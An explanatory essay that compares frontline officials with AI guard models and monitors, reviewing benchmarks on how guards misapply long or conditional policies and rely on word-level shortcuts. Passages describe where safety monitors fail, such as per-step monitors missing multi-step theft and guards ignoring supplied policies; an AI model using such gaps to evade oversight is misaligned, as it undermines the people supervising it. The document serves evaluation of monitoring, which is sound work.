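# AI monitors as frontline enforcers: how limited capacity changes the rules that get applied

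## Frontline enforcers: officials, guard models and monitors

Laws, safety codes and company policies take effect through the people who apply them to individual cases, such as restaurant inspectors and benefits officials. Researchers in public administration have argued for more than half a century that these people do more than carry out the written rules. They have many cases and little time, and the rules they apply in practice can differ considerably from the written ones. Since about 2023, AI developers have given similar work to language models. Some screen conversations against a written policy, and others monitor an AI system while it carries out a task. These models also have limited time and skill, which raises the question of whether they depart from the rules in the same ways officials do.

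The *written rule* is the rule as stated in a law, code or policy. A *frontline enforcer* is the official or model that decides individual cases under a written rule. The *applied rule* is the rule that the enforcer's decisions actually follow, even if it differs from the written one.

Human moderators and later a machine enforced Facebook's short rule against nudity, with different results. In 2008 mothers protested because the company had acted against pictures of them breastfeeding, and Facebook changed the policy to allow such pictures. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) describes what followed. The moderators, who inspected pictures by eye, had to decide whether it was still breastfeeding if the baby was not actually eating, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. The exception didn't say, so they debated the implications of each option and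 settled where the line should run before deciding. Facebook later gave the detection of nudity to a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories it has learned from examples. The classifier removed several of these kinds of picture because its training had fixed the line before any of them arrived. Neither enforcer departed from the policy, but the moderators applied the exception plus a growing set of interpretations, while the classifier applied whatever boundary its training pictures implied.

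### How routines become policy

The best-known explanation of the gap comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. His *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969) used the term "street-level bureaucrat" for a public employee who constantly deals with citizens, has a good deal of independence in making decisions and can considerably affect citizens' lives. The main examples were police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. His *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) extended the argument to welfare offices, legal aid and public housing.

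Lipsky's argument starts from a shortage of time and staff. A policeman who breaks up a bar fight has no time to find out who started it, so he arrests both parties. Judges in big-city lower courts face tens of thousands of cases a year, and in one court Lipsky cites, an observer found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. Hiring more people does not end the shortage, in Lipsky's view, because demand for a free public service grows with the supply. New lanes on the Long Island Expressway drew more drivers until the road was as congested as before, and when Boston opened branch city halls in its neighbourhoods, requests for service rose by a third. Extra staff may also lighten the load too little to change how anyone works, as when a tenth more teachers reduces a class of thirty to twenty-seven.

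Officials also have conflicting instructions to treat everyone alike and to judge each case on its merits. The growing number of written rules makes this harder. Welfare regulations were very long and constantly changing, and police officers could not make an arrest for every offence they saw in a day, so frontline officials had to choose which rules to enforce.

Frontline officials with limited capacity simplify their work by judging cases on a few familiar signs and handling them by habit. Teachers and police officers looking for a culprit start with the known troublemakers. Juvenile-court judges short of time rely on reports from police or probation officers, which in effect moves the decision to whoever wrote the report. Officials also ration their services by making people wait or setting some files aside, and they lower their idea of what the job requires to fit what they can do.

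Lipsky therefore concludes that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Citizens experience a statute only through the decisions officials make under it, so if those decisions follow a routine, the routine is the policy that reaches them. Lipsky compares two legal aid offices in one city. One officially takes only emergencies. The other takes everyone, but its lawyers privately put the neediest first, so both offices help the same people.

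The Boston Housing Authority's experience shows how hard it can be to write a rule that removes this freedom. Under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, it adopted a strict procedure in December 1968. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused them would go back to the bottom of the list. The procedure failed. Staff who disliked it and wanted to keep serving their traditional clients, the elderly white poor, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files went missing, building managers did not report vacancies, and the authority was too busy to check.

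*Discretion* is the room an enforcer has to choose among decisions. The Boston case shows why the term has to cover choices that a rule merely fails to prevent as well as those it grants. In 1969 the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis defined it broadly as an officer's freedom "to make a choice among possible courses of action and inaction", a definition that Goldsmith and Yang (2025) take up in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*. Inaction matters here because the building manager who kept quiet about an empty flat had decided a case.

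Lipsky's material shows officials departing from written rules for two reasons, overload and disagreement, and the difference matters for the comparison with machines. Doctors in the American veterans' hospitals, who were not allowed to treat outpatients, treated them anyway by listing them as patients awaiting admission. When the hospitals began to permit outpatient care, the waiting category at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months. Those doctors objected to the rule, and more time would not have changed that. In Boston both causes operated. Lipsky's evidence, drawn from observation and from other people's field studies, mostly in American cities, does not measure how much each contributes. It is strong evidence that applied rules differ from written ones, but weaker evidence that shortage is the reason in any given office.

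### What a guard model reads and returns

A *guard model* is a model, usually small, that classifies another model's inputs or outputs as allowed or not. In the common design, summarised in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), the guard checks a user's prompt, and sometimes the reply, against a list of hazards. Llama Guard, which set the pattern in 2023, labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories that unsafe text violates. The guard in *Safety Context Injection* (2026) processes the user's query before the protected model does and writes a short assessment, for example that the query is unsafe and concerns violence. Fixed code then extracts a label (safe, unsafe or controversial) and the risk categories, and passes them to the rest of the system.

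A *fixed-taxonomy guard* learns its rule through training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains the traditional method. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. It is not given the policy itself, so it is like a new official who has read all the old files but not the statute. When the policy changes, the developers have to retrain the classifier.

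A *policy-reading guard* receives the written policy together with each case. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes in a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. A games forum, for example, can give it a rule about discussions of cheating and change the rule by editing the text. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard does by reasoning directly from the policy.

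Many guards fall between these types. *SingGuard* (2026) has a built-in list of more than 80 risk types, which an operator can narrow, widen or replace while the guard is in use, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) allows much the same. Guards don't always use the policy they are given. In tests reported in *AdaGuard* (2026), the existing guard Qwen3Guard received the policy as context but kept its own fixed categories. A later section shows that some guards built to read a policy also ignore it.

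Guards also differ in how much detail their verdicts give. *DynaGuard* (2025) presents a guard that applies user-written policies and answers pass or fail, whereas AdaGuard lists the rules broken. A bare "fail" doesn't show whether the guard found the right violation or failed the content for another reason, so a guard may score well while applying a rule quite different from the written one.

A *monitor* reads what an AI system does, says or reasons, and flags violations. It usually watches an agent, a model that carries out a task in steps by running commands, changing files or sending messages. The monitor may receive only the record of these actions, or also the reasoning that the agent wrote down. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a monitor that first searches a tree of policies, on subjects such as privacy and cybersecurity, for the one that applies in context, and then judges the case under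 that policy. Like an inspector with a long rulebook, it has to find the right rule before applying it. A monitor that sees one step at a time also cannot always tell whether copying a file is harmless or the first part of a theft, because that depends on the agent's other steps.

### What can run short

*Capacity* is what an enforcer can bring to a case. Lipsky included staff per client, time and information, and in the book he added inexperience and poor training as limits. Each of these has a rough counterpart in a model.

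| | Official | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes or seconds before a decision is due | Permitted delay before the verdict is due |
| Skill | Training and experience | Size, in parameters, and training examples |
| Information | What the official can find out first | What fits into the context, the text the model reads at once |
| Thought | Attention left over for this case | Reasoning steps before the verdict |
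| Volume | Cases per official | Computing power per case |

Most current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, which is small compared with the models they protect. DynaGuard, for example, comes in versions of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and can work with or without written reasoning. Even at these sizes, guards need graphics processors to run quickly enough, and on ordinary processors they take on the order of seconds. Delay matters most with agents, because a check may hold up every action. *Jev-Guard* reports an average of 58 milliseconds for its model and 240 for the full process of finding a policy and judging the case. Its separate permission check for agents took 1.33 seconds of review time per task, compared with 4.80 for a language model trained as a judge. The researchers observed no policy violations with either method, so the trial does not show whether the slower judge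 would catch more in harder cases.

OpenAI's monitoring works much like a busy agency. Safety Reasoner, its internal guard model that reads policies, is too slow and uses too much computing power to check everything. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews what they pass on. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of all the computing power used. A juvenile-court judge who relies on a probation officer's report is in a similar position, because neither the judge nor Safety Reasoner considers what the first reader leaves out.

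An operator, however, largely sets a model's capacity before the first case arrives, while an official's capacity changes during the day with the length of the queue. Researchers can therefore run the same cases through a guard model with reasoning on and then off to see which parts of the rule it no longer applies, which they cannot do with a police officer.

### What a model lacks

Of the three working conditions in Lipsky's 1969 paper, scarce resources carry over to models fairly easily. Conflicting expectations carry over to the extent that they appear in the policy text, and *ConsisGuard* (2026) concedes that an incomplete or ambiguous policy may still lead a guard to apply it wrongly. The third condition, physical or psychological threat, does not carry over at all. Lipsky used it to explain a good deal, including why police officers were lenient with offenders who seemed sorry and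 harsh with those who showed disrespect.

A guard model has no personal contact with the people it judges. It cannot be afraid of them or see their clothes or skin colour, though the way they write may still influence its judgments. But it also has only the text to work from, whereas an official can ask a question or notice that an applicant has misunderstood the form.

A guard model also has no career. Officials want to keep their independence and get through the day's work, and Lipsky thought these interests set them permanently at odds with their managers. A model's closest equivalent is the reward it received in training. OpenAI rewarded Safety Reasoner for matching the judgments of human experts, and once in service the model receives no reward for clearing a backlog. So the second cause in Lipsky's material, the official who objects to the rule, has no obvious equivalent in an ordinary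 guard. Qwen3Guard resembles the veterans' doctors in keeping its own categories when it receives somebody else's policy. This is more likely because the new text failed to override its training than because the model objects to the policy.

Guard models also differ from human officials in that they do not tire. Lipsky describes workers who despair of ever catching up and grow insensitive to the people in front of them. A guard model applies the same parameters to its ten-thousandth case as to its first, so earlier cases do not affect how it judges later ones. Monitors are a partial exception, because the earlier steps of a long task can fill up the context they use to judge the later ones.

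The last difference, and the one with the largest consequences, is that a model makes the same mistake wherever it runs, while officials err separately. Food inspectors who look over the same kitchen disagree about what they find, and a person whom one official treats badly may do better with the next. Alkhatib and Bernstein give the example of YouTube, where the software that decided which videos could carry advertising treated videos by transgender people as sexually explicit. Such a system can make hundreds of thousands of decisions before anyone corrects it. Yet the uniformity also made the error easy to prove. Creators took the word "transgender" out of a title, left the rest of the video unchanged, and found that it could earn money again. Showing the same bias in a police force takes a large body of records and an argument about what else might explain them.

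### Whether discretion moves to the designers

The comparison so far assumes that the model is the right counterpart to an official. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) argues that automation moves discretion from the front line to the people who design the system, which would make those designers the better counterpart.

They follow two Dutch agencies through the change. Officials who awarded student grants once had enormous leeway. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department, on seeing a student arrive by car, concluded that he could pay for his own education. Computers came in during the 1960s, and by the early 1980s the officials did little more than accept or reject computer-generated decisions. After 1986 they typed in forms. Speeding fines were also automated. A police officer used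 to stop the driver, form an impression and perhaps give only a warning. If the case went further, a prosecutor and a judge could weigh the circumstances again. From 1990 cameras and a central collection agency took over, and fines were fixed according to how far the driver had exceeded the limit. Drivers who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing lost their chance of a lower fine.

The people who wrote the software still had to interpret the law, but they did so once, for everyone. The designers of the grant system built their reading of the travel expense rules into an algorithm, and a court later rejected that reading. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts as the successors of the street-level bureaucrat. *Automated Discretion*, a later review by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), adds that these successors never see an individual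 case. By then computers decided about 90 percent of the 11 million Dutch tax returns filed each year.

Later research supports the thesis only in part. Zouridis and colleagues cite a study in which information technology reduced inspectors' leeway, but the inspectors still found ways to protect what remained. In another study, by Jorna and Wagenaar, officials kept their room for interpretation, but the computer system hid it. As Goldsmith and Yang describe it, the system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion had gone into them. Goldsmith and Yang conclude that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an organisation, reducing it in routine work and sometimes increasing it in complex cases.

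Bovens and Zouridis also acknowledge that the thesis is limited to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases, and that it works best where the law has an if/then form that a programmer can copy, as a speed limit does. Most of the policies that guard models enforce, such as those against harassment or dangerous advice, don't have that form.

Alkhatib and Bernstein answer the Dutch argument. However carefully designers work, an algorithm will meet cases they did not foresee, and in deciding those it fills gaps in the rule, as an official does. But an official who meets a strange case thinks about what the rule is for and adjusts its boundary before deciding, whereas an algorithm applies its existing boundary, often with high confidence, and at best its developers adjust it afterwards. They argue that more training data will not solve this problem, because people keep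 doing new things. Their argument still holds for fixed-taxonomy guards. The designers of these guards do exercise the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis describe when they choose categories and examples, but they do so without knowing what cases will come.

Policy-reading guards arrived after both papers, and neither paper describes them very well. The designer no longer has to define every vague word in advance, so some of the interpretation that had moved into the software now happens when each case is decided. A guard that reasons before its verdict can also do part of what Alkhatib and Bernstein reserved for officials, by considering a rule's purpose when a case is unusual. But it does not retain the result. When the Facebook moderators decided how to treat the picture of the baby who was not eating, their decision also covered the next such picture. A guard that interprets the same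 exception sensibly starts the next case with the same unedited policy and may interpret it differently. Its interpretation lasts only if somebody writes it into the policy, and OpenAI has organised its launches around doing so. It often starts a new model under stricter policies, devotes substantial resources to Safety Reasoner to apply them carefully, and revises the wording as cases come in.

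## What longer and more conditional rules do to accuracy

A policy tends to grow when it is revised as cases come in. Each question that Facebook's moderators settled about breastfeeding pictures, for example, could have become another clause. New clauses add rules and create dependencies, because an exception or a condition changes what another rule requires. They may also introduce concepts that the enforcer has to learn from the policy's own definitions. Unlike Lipsky's officials, who chose which rules to enforce, a guard model has to return a verdict based on the whole policy, so researchers can vary the policy's text and measure how much each of these difficulties reduces accuracy.

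### The arithmetic of many rules

Suppose that a guard judges each rule correctly 97 percent of the time and that its mistakes on different rules are independent. The chance of judging all *n* rules correctly is then 0.97 to the power *n*, which is 61 percent for 16 rules and 37 percent for 33. Under the longer policy, the guard therefore makes at least one mistake in most cases. Any such mistake counts against *exact match*, the share of cases in which a guard names every violated rule and no other.

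Mistakes may not be independent, however. A confusing conversation can lead a guard to misjudge several rules at once, which concentrates the mistakes in fewer cases and leaves more cases entirely correct. At 97 percent accuracy per rule, a guard makes an average of 0.48 mistakes per 16-rule case. If no case contained more than one mistake, 52 percent of cases would have none. If the guard always misjudged either all 16 rules or none, 97 percent of cases would have none.

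Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that a model's mistakes tended to cluster in the same responses. The study gave 15 models up to 12 constraints at once and checked each constraint with fixed code. With eight constraints, a model that met each one about 41 percent of the time met all eight 5.7 percent of the time. If mistakes were independent, it would have met all eight only 0.08 percent of the time.

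Extra rules can also have the opposite effect by lowering the accuracy on each rule. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on characters per line 99 percent of the time when it had no other instruction, and 20 percent of the time when it had five others. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports the same tendency in three newer commercial models, which followed a single instruction about 96 percent of the time. With twenty instructions, the rate fell to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model. The decline may also be sudden. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues with 10 to 500 instructions, in which the strongest models' accuracy held steady up to a threshold and then dropped more sharply.

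All these models were writing text under instructions, where following one instruction can make it harder to follow another. For example, a line limit may leave no room for a required phrase. A guard judges text that already exists, so its rules do not compete in this way. I expect interference to be weaker for guards, but measuring how much weaker would require testing them.

### Three levels of policy

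Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *SafePyramid*. It has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot in ten areas, such as privacy, fraud and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules. The guard has to list the rules the chatbot broke, which average between five and seven per case.

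In one conversation, the founder of a start-up wants to store voice recordings from a smart-home device without asking for consent each time. The chatbot suggests a database layout and some sample code, and keeps recommending a lawyer. The easiest policy for this conversation has 17 rules that a guard can judge separately. About half concern things that happen in the conversation. One of these, for example, bans supplying database fields to someone who wants to avoid consent checks. The others are distractors, which are rules on the same topic that don't apply to anything the chatbot did. The chatbot broke six of the 17 rules.

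The middle policy keeps these rules and adds exceptions and conditions. One exception lifts the ban on database fields if the user says that a boss is pushing for the recordings. The chatbot must then supply the fields and warn that such claims of authority need independent legal verification. The chatbot said only that they "need verification", which counts as too weak under the labels, so it broke the exception's requirement rather than the original ban. Conditions make a rule stricter. Because the founder mentioned a tight deadline and asked for code, recommending a lawyer alongside the code was no longer enough, and the chatbot also had to warn of legal penalties. With these changes, only three of the original six violations remain, and there are four new ones.

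The hardest policy states the same types of rules through a regulatory scheme invented so that models cannot rely on what they know of real law. The founder's conversation enters "Contested Standing" when he claims a research exemption that the chatbot has not checked through a two-step "Containment Verification". A guard has to learn both terms from their definitions and track the conversation's standing from turn to turn.

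Zhang and colleagues tested ten frontier general-purpose models and five guards that accept a written policy. In the main version of the test, the model reads the whole policy and lists the violations. In the other version, it judges one rule at a time, with the related parts of the policy already arranged for it, and a program collects the answers. The table gives the exact-match scores for OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 and the two sizes of its guard gpt-oss-safeguard.

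| Exact match, percent | Independent rules (about 16) | Exceptions and conditions (about 29 rules) | Invented concepts (about 33 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
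| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one rule at a time | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |

Skill with independent rules did not predict skill with the other kinds. xAI's Grok-4.3 scored 52.7 percent on independent rules, close to GPT-5.5, but 19.3 percent on rules with exceptions and conditions and 3.5 percent on rules with invented concepts. These scores date from June 2026. Developers have released stronger general models since, so the frontier scores probably understate what the best models can now do.

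Exact match is also a harsh measure, since a list with one omission counts the same as a list with ten. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a matching score averaged over four thresholds of strictness. In a typical case with six violations, only a perfect list passes at two of the thresholds, while the other two allow one omission and one false alarm. With roughly that much tolerance, GPT-5.5 passes 85 percent of cases with independent rules and 45 percent of those with invented concepts. Many of its failures on the easiest policies are therefore near misses, which an operator would hardly notice if they only wanted to know whether a conversation broke any rule.

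The policies get longer at each level, so exact match would fall even if the added rules were no harder than the first ones. If mistakes are independent, GPT-5.5's 54.0 percent exact match on 16 rules corresponds to about 96 percent accuracy per rule. At that accuracy, exact match would be roughly 33 percent with 29 rules and 28 percent with 33. The actual scores were 35.3 and 12.9 percent. The number of rules is therefore enough to explain GPT-5.5's drop when exceptions and conditions are added. Its score with invented concepts is much lower than rule count alone would explain.

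The same calculation predicts 18 and 14 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, far above the actual 2.0 and 0.2 percent, so the guard had serious trouble with the dependencies themselves. The calculation is only a guide, because the added rules are not equally hard and many of the exceptions never apply. A policy of 29 independent rules would have properly separated the effect of length from that of dependencies, but SafePyramid does not include one.

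The labels on the hardest policies may also contain errors. Three frontier models voted on whether the chatbot had broken each rule, and one of them, GPT-5.4, reached only 15.7 percent exact match on these policies when it took a smaller version of the test. The voters had to cite evidence and pass a quiz on the invented concepts, so their joint verdict should be better than a single model's reading. Human experts checked random samples and agreed with the labels more than 90 percent of the time. Even so, small errors in the labels add up across rules, just as a guard's mistakes do. If the labels were right for 98 percent of rules, a perfect reader would match all of them in 72 percent of cases with 16 rules and 51 percent of cases with 33. Zhang and colleagues did not give the test to trained people, so nobody knows whether an experienced official would do much better.

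### Combining rules and understanding them

A guard can fail under a long policy because it does not understand the rules or because it cannot combine them. Having it judge one rule at a time helps distinguish these causes. Doing so raised the average matching score of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b from 23.6 to 52.4 percent, and that of the 20b version from 22.5 to 44.5 percent. The gain was largest where rules depended on one another, with the larger guard's exact match rising from 2.0 to 42.3 percent. A guard that did not understand the exceptions would probably not have improved this much. Its main difficulty was finding the exceptions that applied to each rule and working out their combined effect across the whole policy.

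*DynaGuard* relied on the same difference to create its training data. GPT-4o, a general model, labeled each conversation against one rule at a time, because such models judge best that way. The guard model then had to learn the harder task of deciding whether a conversation broke any rule in the whole policy.

When GPT-5.5 saw rules one at a time instead of in a full policy, its average matching score rose only from 54.2 to 55.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that processing a full policy is less of an obstacle for frontier models. But the average combines two opposite changes. GPT-5.5 did somewhat worse on independent rules, perhaps because neighbouring rules help show where each one stops. On rules with exceptions and conditions, its exact match rose from 35.3 to 51.5 percent, so it also had trouble combining rules, though much less than the guards did.

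When rules used invented concepts, judging them one at a time helped little. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 12 percent, and the larger guard reached only 8.0 percent. The models had trouble with the meaning of the rules, which no rearrangement of the rules fixes. Some smaller guards failed in this way even on ordinary rules. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version judged all the rules correctly in 6.5 percent of the cases with independent rules and in almost none of the other cases. For a policy with 16 rules, 6.5 percent corresponds to about 84 percent accuracy per rule if the mistakes were independent.

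In the one-at-a-time version, somebody has already sorted out which parts of the policy belong together, so the guard model has less to work out. It also reasons afresh about each rule, which under the middle policy means about 29 rounds of reasoning instead of one. The gain therefore comes from some mixture of better organisation and more computing, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

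In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues left more of the organising to the model. They ran Claude-Opus-4.7, a frontier model from Anthropic, inside Claude Code, which lets a model work through a task in steps and use tools. On a sample of 900 cases, exact match hardly changed for independent rules, but it rose from 33.3 to 41.1 percent for rules with exceptions and conditions. With invented concepts it rose by only one point, to 20.4 percent, although the lists contained noticeably fewer mistakes. A better procedure helped most when the difficulty was how the rules fit together, as did a better arrangement of the text.

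### Mistakes that rewrite the rule

With independent rules, most models erred mainly on the rules that were relevant to the conversation. These often accounted for more than 90 percent of the errors, even though distractors made up half of each policy. When Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of GPT-5.5's errors on the relevant rules, they attributed 54 percent to matching on surface words. One rule forbade the chatbot to suggest that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it had written. The chatbot had mentioned that "some might argue" for giving the AI credit, but then explained that most academic guidelines rule out AI co-authors. GPT-5.5 reported a violation because the response used similar words to the rule, even though it made the opposite point.

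In 58 percent of the sampled errors on distractors, GPT-5.5 similarly dropped a word that limited the rule. For example, it treated a ban on giving exact deadlines for deleting biometric data as a ban on mentioning deletion times, and applied it to a chatbot that had said to delete the data "after the event, perhaps".

Once the policies included exceptions, these became the largest source of error for most models. A common mistake was applying an exception to a case that did not meet its terms. For example, one exception covered users who asked only about the ethics of balancing religious freedom against child welfare, and not about practical criteria for moderators. GPT-5.5 applied it because the user had asked one such ethical question, even though the user had also asked for practical criteria. Such a mistake can count twice, because the guard may wrongly report a breach of the exception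 and also wrongly excuse a breach of the original rule. This is another reason mistakes under a conditional policy are not independent.

In these examples, the guard applies the written rule without its qualifications. It treats "suggest" as "mention", drops "exact", and treats "only" as "at all". Random error would instead make the guard too strict in some cases and too lenient in others, without changing the rule it applies overall. Someone who carefully narrows a prohibition may find that the guard enforces the broad version. A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the guard relied on the rule's wording. *LPG* (2026) tested for this by deleting the violated rule and checking whether the verdict changed.

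Some of the errors under the hardest policies are mistakes in listing violations. When a condition makes another rule stricter, the guard is supposed to list only that other rule. GPT-5.5 usually did so when the policy used ordinary language. When the same kind of condition used invented concepts, it began to list the condition as a violation too, and false alarms of this type rose from 2 to 26 percent of cases. An operator could tolerate this error more easily than a wrongly excused violation, but exact match treats them alike. The same confusion may partly explain why the guards' accuracy collapsed under whole policies, since a guard that judges one rule at a time doesn't have to produce a list.

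### When more reasoning helps

Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most with complicated policies. Zhang and colleagues compared its low and highest reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. The higher setting made little difference with independent rules, but it raised the matching score by 5.5 points with exceptions and conditions and by 14.5 points with invented concepts. *DynaGuard* reports a consistent result for policies whose rules a guard can mostly judge separately. The guard's F1 score, which combines how many violations it catches with how many of its alarms are justified, differed by only 1.3 points between the modes with and without written reasoning.

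A small guard can also do worse with more reasoning. Researchers at the bank Capital One tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at three reasoning settings while developing their own guard, which they described in *AdaGuard* in October 2026. Their guard is unrelated to the one of the same name mentioned earlier. On policies that the researchers had kept out of their own training data, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 score of 86.7 percent at the low setting, 86.6 at medium and 77.7 at high, while the average time per case rose from 8 seconds to 63. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b only had to judge whether the input broke any policy, so the extra reasoning may have added little and created more chances to abandon a correct first answer.

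The Capital One team designed its training around that risk, giving the guard the largest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the largest penalty when reasoning overturned a correct one. The trained guard decides for each policy whether to reason. On the unseen policies, it scored 88.2 percent both when it made that choice and when it always reasoned, compared with 86.6 percent without reasoning. Reasoning therefore helps a guard when the policy leaves something to work out, but may make its verdicts worse when it doesn't.

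### A hundred rules without a collapse

The other *AdaGuard*, published in September 2026 by researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology and Fudan University, seems at first to contradict SafePyramid. Its 8-billion-parameter guard judges the records of AI agents under policies of up to 100 rules. For policies with 51 to 100 rules, it scored 77.2 percent exact match, almost the same as its 77.1 percent over the whole test. By the earlier arithmetic, the guard would need to be at least 99.5 percent accurate per rule to score that high, though it is much smaller than GPT-5.5.

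Much of the difference comes from the test cases. Half of the 1,000 test examples contain no violation, so a guard that always answered "none" would score 50 percent overall. In SafePyramid, where a case has five to seven violations on average, the same answer would score almost zero. The published error rates imply that the 8B guard was right on about 484 of the 500 compliant examples and named the exact set of violations in about 287 of the other 500. Its exact match on examples with a violation is therefore about 57 percent, which is still good but less surprising than its overall score.

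The added length was also undemanding. The researchers lengthened policies partly by adding relevant rules that the agent had not broken. These rules resemble SafePyramid's distractors, which caused few errors there. A guard can pass over fifty such rules without working out how they affect one another.

The guard also benefited from training on 10,939 examples of the same kind as the test. GPT-5.2, a general model without that training, matched the correct answer exactly 52.7 percent of the time, mainly because it reported violations in about four in ten compliant examples. When there was a violation, it named the exact set of violations about 47 percent of the time, not far behind the specialised guard. On DynaGuard's test, which neither model had trained for, GPT-5.2 did better, scoring 82.9 percent to the 8B guard's 70.7 percent. The policies in that test have a median of ten rules, and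 a few have many more.

These results suggest that dependencies between rules matter more than length for small guards. Gpt-oss-safeguard-120b fell from 38.6 to 2.0 percent when exceptions and conditions brought its policies to 29 rules, while the 8B guard handled more than 50 rules that mostly did not apply. But the two tests differ in too many other ways to be conclusive. *AdaGuard* also includes changes to exceptions and thresholds in its training examples, and it warns that its short and long policies differ in content. A proper experiment would keep the number of rules fixed and vary how many of them refer to one another. The result would help determine how complex written rules should be, because real policies grow largely by adding exceptions.

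### Several policies at once

Operators often enforce more than one policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model received several policies together with each text. The model got credit only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. Gpt-oss-safeguard-120b succeeded in 46.3 percent of cases, the 20b version in 43.6 percent and the general model gpt-5-thinking in 43.2 percent. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner did best, with 52.2 percent.

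The larger guard's low score of 46.3 percent is compatible with fairly good judgment on each policy, because mistakes add up across policies here as well. OpenAI does not state how many policies came with each text. If there were five and mistakes were independent, the guard would have been right about each policy 86 percent of the time. With ten policies, it would have been right 93 percent of the time.

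The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same task. The larger guard has about six times as many parameters as the smaller one but scored less than three points higher. The general models from which OpenAI developed the two guards scored about 32 percent, so training them to reason from a written policy made a bigger difference, adding 11 to 14 points.

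## Shortcuts: deciding by cues instead of the written rule

A guard can reach the right verdict without applying the policy. Suppose a shop forbids its chatbot to promise refunds. *DynaGuard* recounts a real case in which Air Canada was held legally accountable for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. A guard could check whether each reply makes a promise. It could also flag every reply that contains the word "refund", which is much less work and usually gives the same answer. A *shortcut* is an easier test that usually agrees with the rule but depends on a cue, such as a word, instead of on what the rule covers.

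| Chatbot's reply | Verdict by the cue (the word "refund") | Verdict by the rule (no promised refunds) |
|---|---|---|
| "Your refund will arrive on Friday." | Violation | Violation |
| "We open at nine." | Allowed | Allowed |
| "I can't promise you a refund." | Violation | Allowed |
| "You'll have your money back by Friday." | Allowed | Violation |

If 95 of 100 test replies are like the top two, the word test is 95 percent accurate. A guard that reads every reply properly but makes five random mistakes gets the same score, because accuracy only measures how many answers are right, not which ones. If the shop then changes its policy to allow refunds, the careful reader's verdicts change, while the word test keeps flagging the same replies. Researchers can therefore look for a shortcut by keeping the case fixed and changing the rule.

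### Deleting one rule

*LPG*, published in May 2026, reports such a test. The researchers used conversations from DynaGuard's test set, where policies average about 14 rules. When a conversation broke a rule, they deleted only that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe" even though the conversation was unchanged. In a separate test on different cases, they kept all the rules but shuffled their order, which should not affect the verdict.

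| Model | Switched to "safe" after the deletion, percent | Accuracy in the original order, percent | Accuracy after reordering, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small general model | 64 | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 82 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36 | 81.7 | 74.2 |

DynaGuard-8B is the only one of the three trained to enforce written policies. It was the most accurate on the policies in their original order, but the least likely to change its verdict when the rule supporting that verdict was no longer there.

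The researchers also deleted the entire policy. All three models then answered "safe" almost every time, and their F1 scores fell from between 27 and 57 percent to below 6. A model could do this just by noticing that the list is missing and concluding that nothing can violate it, so the drop doesn't show that the models apply individual rules. Removing one rule out of fourteen is a harder test, because the prompt looks almost the same and only a model that has tied its verdict to that rule has a reason to change it. DynaGuard-8B's results are consistent with a cruder check, in which the model fails a conversation if it looks bad and there is some policy for it to break.

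### Whether specialised training is to blame

The LPG paper concludes that training DynaGuard on policies "eroded" its ability to reason about them, an ability that general models keep. The comparison supports this less firmly than the table suggests. A verdict can switch to "safe" only if the model first called the case unsafe, and Qwen3-4B seldom did. Its accuracy and F1 score imply that it correctly flagged violations in only about 7 percent of all examples, compared with 18 percent for DynaGuard-8B. Qwen3-4B's 64 percent is therefore based on a small group of violations, probably the most obvious ones.

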